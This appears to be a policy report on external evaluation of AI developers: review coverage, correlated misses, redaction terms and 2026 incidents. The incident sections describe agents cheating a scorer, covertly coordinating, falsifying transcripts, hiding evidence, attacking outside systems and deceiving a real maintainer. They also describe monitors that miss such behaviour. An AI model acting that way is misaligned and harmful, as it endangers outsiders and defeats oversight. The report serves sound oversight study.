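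The index compares companies with each other, so OpenAI's high rank is consistent with the gaps in its map. OpenAI can have more outside testing than its rivals while nobody checks whether it keeps its commitments. The index is most useful for deciding which company's reviews to map next.

Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises them "when available and feasible", according to Charnock and colleagues. Neither phrase specifies which claims an outsider will test for the next model. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but this can't be counted as coverage until a company names an evaluator and a scope.

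When a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can test the model in any configuration without the company's consent, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Such tests can fill many of the rows on what the model can do, but the evaluator still needs an invitation to fill the rows on training, internal use and the company's decisions.

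## Combining the findings, checking the repairs and publishing the results

A coverage map records which claims outsiders have reviewed. Three reviews of a claim do not justify three times the confidence of one, because all three may miss the same things.

### How much a second or third review adds

Suppose three reviews examine the same system, and each has a 30% chance of missing any given flaw. If the reviews are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss a flaw is:

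0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that 20% of the flaws are invisible to all three reviews, perhaps because the developer withheld the same records from each of them. Each review still misses 30% of flaws overall. The invisible flaws make up 20 of those 30 percentage points, so the other 10 come from the visible flaws, and each review misses 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5% of the visible ones. The share that all three miss is now:

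0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125) = 0.2016, or about 20%

Each review on its own is as good as before, but together the reviews miss more than seven times as many flaws. Three more reviews with the same access would make almost no difference. One more review with different access, which could detect every kind of flaw and missed 30% of each kind, would reduce the share of flaws missed by all the reviews to about 6%.

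These numbers are only illustrations. UK AISI does not know how often its own light tests miss problems, and the miss rate of a whole review would be even harder to measure. But software engineers have measured shared failures in a similar setting. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs almost never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed at once on a couple of inputs.

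Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team's program is more likely to fail on the hard ones. Littlewood and Miller added in 1989 that teams can do better by deliberately using different methods, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. An evaluator missing a flaw is only roughly like a program failing on an input, but the same reasoning applies, so a developer gains more from a review with a new method or new access than from another review of the same kind.

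Evaluators of frontier models share several weaknesses. Models often suspect they are being tested, whoever runs the test. None of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators can read the company's internal chat, so all four could miss a problem that staff discussed only there. Evaluators also increasingly rely on AI to read their evidence. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident considered their AI agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. If several evaluators use similar agents to search transcripts, the agents may overlook the same passages.

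### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two reviews cover the same ground, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals, and software engineers adapted it to the inspection of documents and code. The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total number of flaws, n1 and n2 are the numbers that the first and second reviews found, and m is the number that both found.

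Suppose one review finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second review found half of the 12 flaws known from the first, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). The two reviews found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 that neither review found.

The estimate holds only under certain assumptions:

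- Both reviews examined the same system, with the same scope, and the system did not change in between.
- Neither team knew what the other had found.
- Within each review, all flaws were about equally easy to find.
- Someone can tell reliably whether two reports describe the same flaw.

The third assumption usually fails. Both teams find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. The calculation also leaves out flaws that neither team could see. If 20% of all flaws were invisible, as in the earlier example, the estimate of 20 would cover only the visible ones. The total would be 25, and 9 flaws would remain unfound instead of 4.

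The estimate of unseen flaws also depends on how the teams match their reports, especially with numbers this small. If they decide that two matched reports describe different flaws, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimate rises from 4 to 7. If they instead find one more match, it falls to about 2.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested such methods on software inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Two reviews are very few, so an estimate of no unseen flaws is a poor reason to stop looking, though an estimate of several is a good reason to continue.

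This check works only when reviews share a scope. If one team tests biology safeguards and another tests internal monitoring, they cannot find the same flaw, so m is zero and the formula gives no answer. Seven of the fifteen claims in the map of OpenAI's reviews have only one named evaluator, so there are no findings to compare. The four private firms that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra shared a target, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, so the formula gives no answer there either.

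A developer could create some overlap with little extra work by asking two evaluators to review the same small area, such as a single monitor, and to keep separate lists of findings until both had finished. This would duplicate some work, which is hard to justify in a four-day review but much easier to justify in a four-month one.

### When findings conflict

Two evaluators can report different results for the same model without either making a mistake. They may have tested different versions, switched on different safeguards or put in different amounts of effort. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, for instance, a team with a small token budget could easily have concluded that the same model was weaker.

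Two teams that both say they test for deception may be measuring quite different behaviour, because test designers have so many details to vary. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's view that, for this reason, no single team can explore every useful scenario.

Even a single set of data can support several answers. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, here the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

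| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence. A summary of Sol's reviews that included only "11 hours" would omit METR's doubts about the figure, its conclusion and the evidence behind it.

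Anthropic and METR disagreed more directly over the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's and METR's numbers were very close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators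 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, so its public sentence was right to put the figure below 2. But the sentence left out how uncertain the estimate was, which matters a great deal so close to a threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from about 1.3 to 3. With ranges this wide, more data of the same kind may not show whether the company is above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the later assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she did not present this as METR's position.

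Anthropic set the threshold and also decides whether the company has crossed it. METR could publish its dissent but could not overrule the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood under its safety policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

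A developer could avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what to do when a result's uncertainty range includes the threshold. To be cautious, it could treat the threshold as crossed until it has better evidence. The least reliable test could then hold up a release, so the evaluators should first rerun the conflicting tests on the same version with the same settings. If the results still disagree, the developer can record both and the reasons for the difference. Averaging them would hide the disagreement from whoever has to decide.

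### The METR–Redwood pilot and the checking of repairs

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. According to CNA, OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring.

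OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

There is no evidence that OpenAI's statement is wrong. But a developer can sincerely believe a repair works when it stops the reported attack but not a slight variation of it. To check a repair properly, an evaluator would need to repeat the original attack, try variations, and confirm that the change had not broken something else. Because the statement refers to "production safeguards", it is also unclear what happened to any weaknesses in other systems, such as those still in development.

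OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while the researchers worked. They assessed it as it stood on or before July 21, so the version described in the summary was at least three months old when the summary appeared. A new check would have to cover the added parts as well as the repairs.

SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI had corrected the model's weak refusals. It had time to do this before the public release because it had reported early. An agreement that reserves a few days for retesting would make this a normal part of a review, so that it no longer depends on how quickly the evaluator finds the problem.

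Repairs to a model's behaviour can mislead even a careful evaluator. METR learned from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, concealed misbehaviour and, in some incidents, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behaviour and that the company had shared it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. A clean retest would look the same whether training had removed the misbehaviour or only hidden it. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine which has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

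A combined list of findings should therefore record whether the developer reports a repair, whether an evaluator has repeated the original test, and whether anyone has tried variations, rather than just marking each finding "open" or "fixed". So far, the repairs after the METR–Redwood pilot have been reported but not retested.

### Who controls what the public sees

Developers usually have some right to review a report before publication, but the terms vary between companies and between reviews at the same company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the earliest in the table. The last two reviews are part of OpenAI's embedded assessments.

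| Review | What the developer can remove or block | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies | Some confidential material | Whether redacted material was important to the conclusions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Conclusions that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (CNA) | Sensitive information, in a summary that was already brief | Nothing about individual redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
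| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI (thezvi) | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

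The right to disclose redactions matters even when the developer removes nothing. METR stated in its four-company report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of that report know that METR could have complained and did not, but readers of the METR–Redwood summary cannot infer the same, because the evaluators were not free to complain. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

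The same right is less satisfying when the developer redacts a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The redactions also limited how far METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration, as KSL reported, and covered its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

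McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that they were justified because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to prevent a second qualified group from reading the full report in confidence and saying whether it agrees with METR. A second opinion would be particularly valuable because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

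Some protection against censorship is only informal. METR and OpenAI understood that OpenAI would review the Sol report to catch confidential information, not to judge the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It considers such reviews reasonable and called the evaluation an excellent step forward. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The understanding worked in June, when METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring, but an alarming conclusion would have tested it more.

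Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an attestation, to publish anything it knows only from employees. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing such statements about things evaluators learn informally (Boise State Public Radio). The company can't later dismiss an attested statement as a misunderstanding, as it could an employee's remark. But the statement is still the company's own account, so anyone who combines the reviews should count it as the developer's evidence, not as an independent finding. If OpenAI declines to attest, readers may never learn what the employee said.

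Limits on publishing results from unreleased models can change the conclusions readers draw. thezvi describes how METR's assessment of Anthropic depended on such models. From the public models alone, a reader could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. When METR included recent internal models, the estimated speedup rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump no longer fitted the data. Under Transluce's terms with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would have seen that comparison, but the public would not.

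Different terms also make the reviews harder to combine. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different conditions for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Some variation makes sense, since Goodfire's work on a model's internal activity exposes different secrets from Transluce's work on alignment tests. But if Apollo can publish a finding that Transluce would have to withhold, an outsider comparing their reports may mistake a difference in contracts for a difference in results. A common rule on disclosing redactions would remove much of this confusion without requiring OpenAI to reveal anything about its models.

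### What a reader of a system card can check

The developer also decides which outside findings to include in a system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports them "where possible and relevant". It had given evaluators both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model, so a reader needs to know which version produced each result. The reader also needs to know whether OpenAI left out any findings it considered irrelevant.

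Stanford University's transparency index offers a useful way to read such documents. Its researchers check whether the developer has answered specific questions, one at a time. One question in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is what methods OpenAI used to acquire the data for its model. The o3 system card names broad sources, such as public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. This does not answer the question, and OpenAI scored zero on it.

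The index scores disclosure, so a high score would not show that a safety claim is true. The same approach works for external evaluations, however, and METR's published report on GPT-5.6 Sol makes a good trial:

| Question | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| Which version did METR test? | The final checkpoint, and one without the usual safeguards |
| Does the score depend on the scoring rule? | Yes, enormously; METR gives all three results |
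| Could OpenAI have blocked the conclusions? | Yes, where they depended on non-public information |
| What happened in the internal incidents? | Only an outline |
| Are the other test scores that OpenAI gave METR correct? | METR's report gives no way to check |

The first three answers are available because METR wrote its own report. If a system card is the only source, the reader usually cannot learn what the evaluator asked for but did not get, whether the developer removed anything, or whether anyone outside the company retested a repair.

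Comparing the card with the evaluator's report can also reveal a selective summary, which readers could not detect from the card alone. For example, a developer could truthfully write that METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed low risk, but omit METR's view that the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold.

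## What the incidents of 2026 show about risks left unexamined

Between January and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and one model also tried to deceive a real person. For each incident, we can ask whether an external evaluator had looked at the risk beforehand. An incident after a review doesn't prove that the review's scope was too narrow, because evaluators can look for a problem and miss it.

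### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

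The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and that the agents also compromised accounts on four other online services.

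About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no known external review of the prototype before July. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are ready or intended for public use, so a prototype like this one could easily go without any external testing.

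METR already knew from its June review that Sol often cheated and, by OpenAI's own account, sometimes concealed misbehaviour. No outsider is known to have examined whether OpenAI could contain thousands of such agents at once. METR and Redwood did review OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, but they began on July 21, eight days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

### What METR and Redwood could establish

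OpenAI commissioned the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the incident, and METR and Redwood to study how the models had behaved. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Under an agreement reached on July 29, the investigators could address seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
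3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, June 26 to July 13. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

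METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the facts in the report, but its tone may be gentler than if the investigator had a guaranteed right of access.

The investigation improved greatly when OpenAI supplied more data. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind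 each one. They concluded that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other evaluators who depend on a developer's records can use the same kind of check.

The investigators also could not question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

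The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In their summaries, they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under study. One summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

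Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. Such help may be harder to get in future because OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved.

Under the agreement, METR and Redwood could not investigate agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or the agents' later compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They also could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate. On all these subjects, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication or try to confirm.

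### UK AISI's July test

The second incident happened at an evaluator. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

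In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

To measure what the models could do at full strength, UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block harmful hacking. The model had therefore not escaped, and nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

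UK AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour but had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation in real time.

In July, Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions to hijack other people's AI tools. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator had tested the model for this kind of behaviour before then. Anthropic's system card described its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. That benchmark measures how well models resist being hijacked by hidden instructions, not whether they plant such instructions themselves.

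### The October reports on Mythos 5

UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. The researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

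After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers keep such files.

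Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, which the researchers suspect was partly because it recognised an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

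These replays began when the model had already prepared its attack, so they show how hard the model was to stop, not how often it would start an attack. Anthropic also replayed the incident from a chosen point. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore unusually prone to attack, though UK AISI's wider experiments show that newer models still have some tendency to do so.

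UK AISI and Anthropic were each investigating an event for which they bore some responsibility, because UK AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. They shared their findings with each other, and a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three earlier incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built and that Anthropic regularly ran before releasing a model. A mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet, although their prompts stated that they had no access.

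Anthropic considers the incident with Mythos 5 the worst. The model published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In a third, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

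Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the January incident, which came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other tests, and found no further incidents as severe.

External evaluation of these risks was patchy. The partner's tests measured whether a model could hack a target. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. METR's March exercise covered some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, but it is unclear whether these included the ones used for cybersecurity tests.

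Anthropic admits that its own checks before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one. In a test based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

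Monitoring might have caught some of the behaviour sooner. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When Anthropic analysed the four earlier incidents, it found that its new live monitors reliably caught such actions. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm had occurred. An evaluator who tests only one kind of monitor could therefore misjudge the whole system.

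### Who was responsible for containing the tests

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests itself, so it was responsible for containing those agents. In UK AISI's case, the evaluator was mostly responsible, because it controlled the test systems and chose to allow internet access. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI were also partly responsible, because they let UK AISI run their models without the usual filters.

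Responsibility for Anthropic's four incidents is harder to assign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the mistake was in the partner's test environment. But Anthropic ran these tests regularly and could also have checked whether the connection was closed. Each company may have relied on the other to check. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

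OpenAI has had similar trouble in outside tests. On August 4, it published a statement about UK AISI's test and a second, unrelated incident at another testing partner, according to the website Noqta. A developer whose models cause problems at two evaluators has reason to set common containment rules for all its evaluators instead of letting each choose its own.

Whoever controls the network is best placed to contain a test, since nobody else can close the connection or stop the run. But the developer usually knows more about what the model has done before. For example, OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. An evaluator planning to run many copies of a model side by side would want to know this. In UK AISI's test, one agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge,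 and later agents found and used its accounts.

Earlier warnings could have helped UK AISI, which stopped its test two days before Anthropic published its first three incidents. If the institute had known about those incidents before July 25, it would have had a strong reason to restrict internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

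UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber test, and it is introducing live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. UK AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is sensible when the purpose of a test is to find out how a model behaves.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

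METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents on July 28, the day UK AISI discovered an incident of its own. Under the proposal, AI companies would keep a systematic record of cases in which agents clearly act against the intentions of their developers or users, and independent investigators would study the most serious ones in depth. A central question would be what "motives" drove the behaviour. According to the news site The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

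The Hugging Face investigation was only a partial trial of the idea. Six of its seven questions closely matched questions in METR's proposal, but the agreement with OpenAI left out three others:

- Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could the developer correct it?

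These omitted questions bear most directly on the root cause. METR and Redwood could describe how the agents went from an impossible task to an attack, but not why training had produced agents that would do this.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it much broader access than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, whereas the investigators had six days at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should let METR look for a broader pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

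Anthropic's changing account of its incidents supports the case for outside investigation. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. In September, after more careful analysis, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own reasoning. An independent investigator might have questioned the first explanation sooner, though Anthropic corrected it publicly before METR had reported.

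A root-cause investigation may also fail to find a root cause, though it can still suggest a remedy. Anthropic examined its models' behaviour and training data back to the Claude 4 series, with access that few outsiders have, and could not identify a single origin of the biased reasoning. It did find that more alignment training reduced the problem.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which was recorded only when staff assembled transcripts for METR. Another developer could report fewer incidents just because it had read fewer transcripts. METR's proposed record would be more useful if companies also had to state what they had searched.

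### Not covered, missed or unknown

A review can cover a risk and miss it simply because the behaviour is rare. In UK AISI's test, Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs. If that is its true rate and each run is independent, the chance that another 35 runs would show nothing is:

(34/35)³⁵ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

With only ten runs, the chance of missing the behaviour rises to about 75%. This calculation is rough because some agents in UK AISI's test used what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models had clean results, but they shared 44 runs, an average of about nine each, which is too few to rule out behaviour as rare as Sol's.

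The table applies the same distinction to the incidents. "Not covered" means no earlier external review of the risk is known, so the entry could change if a private review were disclosed.

| Risk | External review before the incident | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prototype attacks outsiders | None known | Not covered |
| OpenAI fails to contain its test agents | None known | Not covered |
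| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats and hides misbehaviour | METR, June 2026 | Covered and found |
| Mythos 5 attacks outsiders to complete a task | Unclear | Unknown |
| UK AISI's test gives agents a route to real people | None known | Not covered |
| The partner's test environment at Anthropic has an open internet connection | None known | Not covered |
| Anthropic fails to notice misbehaviour in tests | METR, March 2026, some monitoring systems | Unknown |
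| OpenAI's models exceed the limits at a second testing partner | Unclear | Unknown |

No external review clearly fits the category "covered but missed". The nearest example is Anthropic's internal alignment assessment of Mythos 5, which looked for misbehaviour but did not reveal how severe it could be. Some of the unknown cases may turn out to be misses once more details are public. According to The Indian Express, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed misbehaviour by their agents, and the earlier reviews in those cases would need the same examination.

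METR had found Sol's cheating, and OpenAI knew about the concealment, yet OpenAI still ran Sol in a test that it could not contain. The case therefore does not fit either of the usual categories, a risk that no one examined or one that evaluators failed to find. A broader METR review would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI needed to use what was already known about Sol when it designed the test.

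Three of the four risks marked "not covered" concern the environments where developers and evaluators test models. External evaluators usually examine the model or the developer's safeguards, so an unsafe test environment can go unnoticed even after several reviews of the model. A developer could add a row to its coverage map for the claim that tests of its models cannot harm outsiders, including tests run on an evaluator's systems. The evaluator running a test should not be the only one to check that claim. A security firm or another evaluator could inspect the environment before the test without access to the model.

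## What laws and public commitments require of developers

American law did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to commission any of the outside reviews that preceded the incidents of 2026. Several laws, bills and public commitments now address external evaluation, but their legal force varies widely. They differ on whether a developer must use an outside evaluator, who chooses the evaluator, what the review must cover, and whether anyone must check that the reviews, taken together, are complete.

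### The European Union's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help companies comply. Georgetown University's research centre CSET explains that the Code is voluntary. Because the Act is binding and the Code is not, some accounts call external evaluation compulsory in the EU and others call it a recommendation.

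Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They can skip this step if a model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if they cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and those means need not include an external evaluator. The Code is not legislation, even for signatories. A signatory that ignored the requirement would lose its simplest way of showing compliance and would have to persuade the EU's AI Office some other way.

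The exceptions leave room for judgement. Under the first, the developer itself compares its new model with the older one, partly on information that only it has. The second, for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator in time, may matter more because evaluators are scarce. However, a developer may also fail to find one because it started looking too late.

The developer chooses the evaluator, within limits. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "independent external" evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and as free from its control when they reach conclusions. This definition still allows the developer to pay the evaluator. A small nonprofit that got half its income from one developer would probably not qualify. Accenture could argue that it would survive without Anthropic's fees, though it would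 still need a suitable policy on conflicts of interest.

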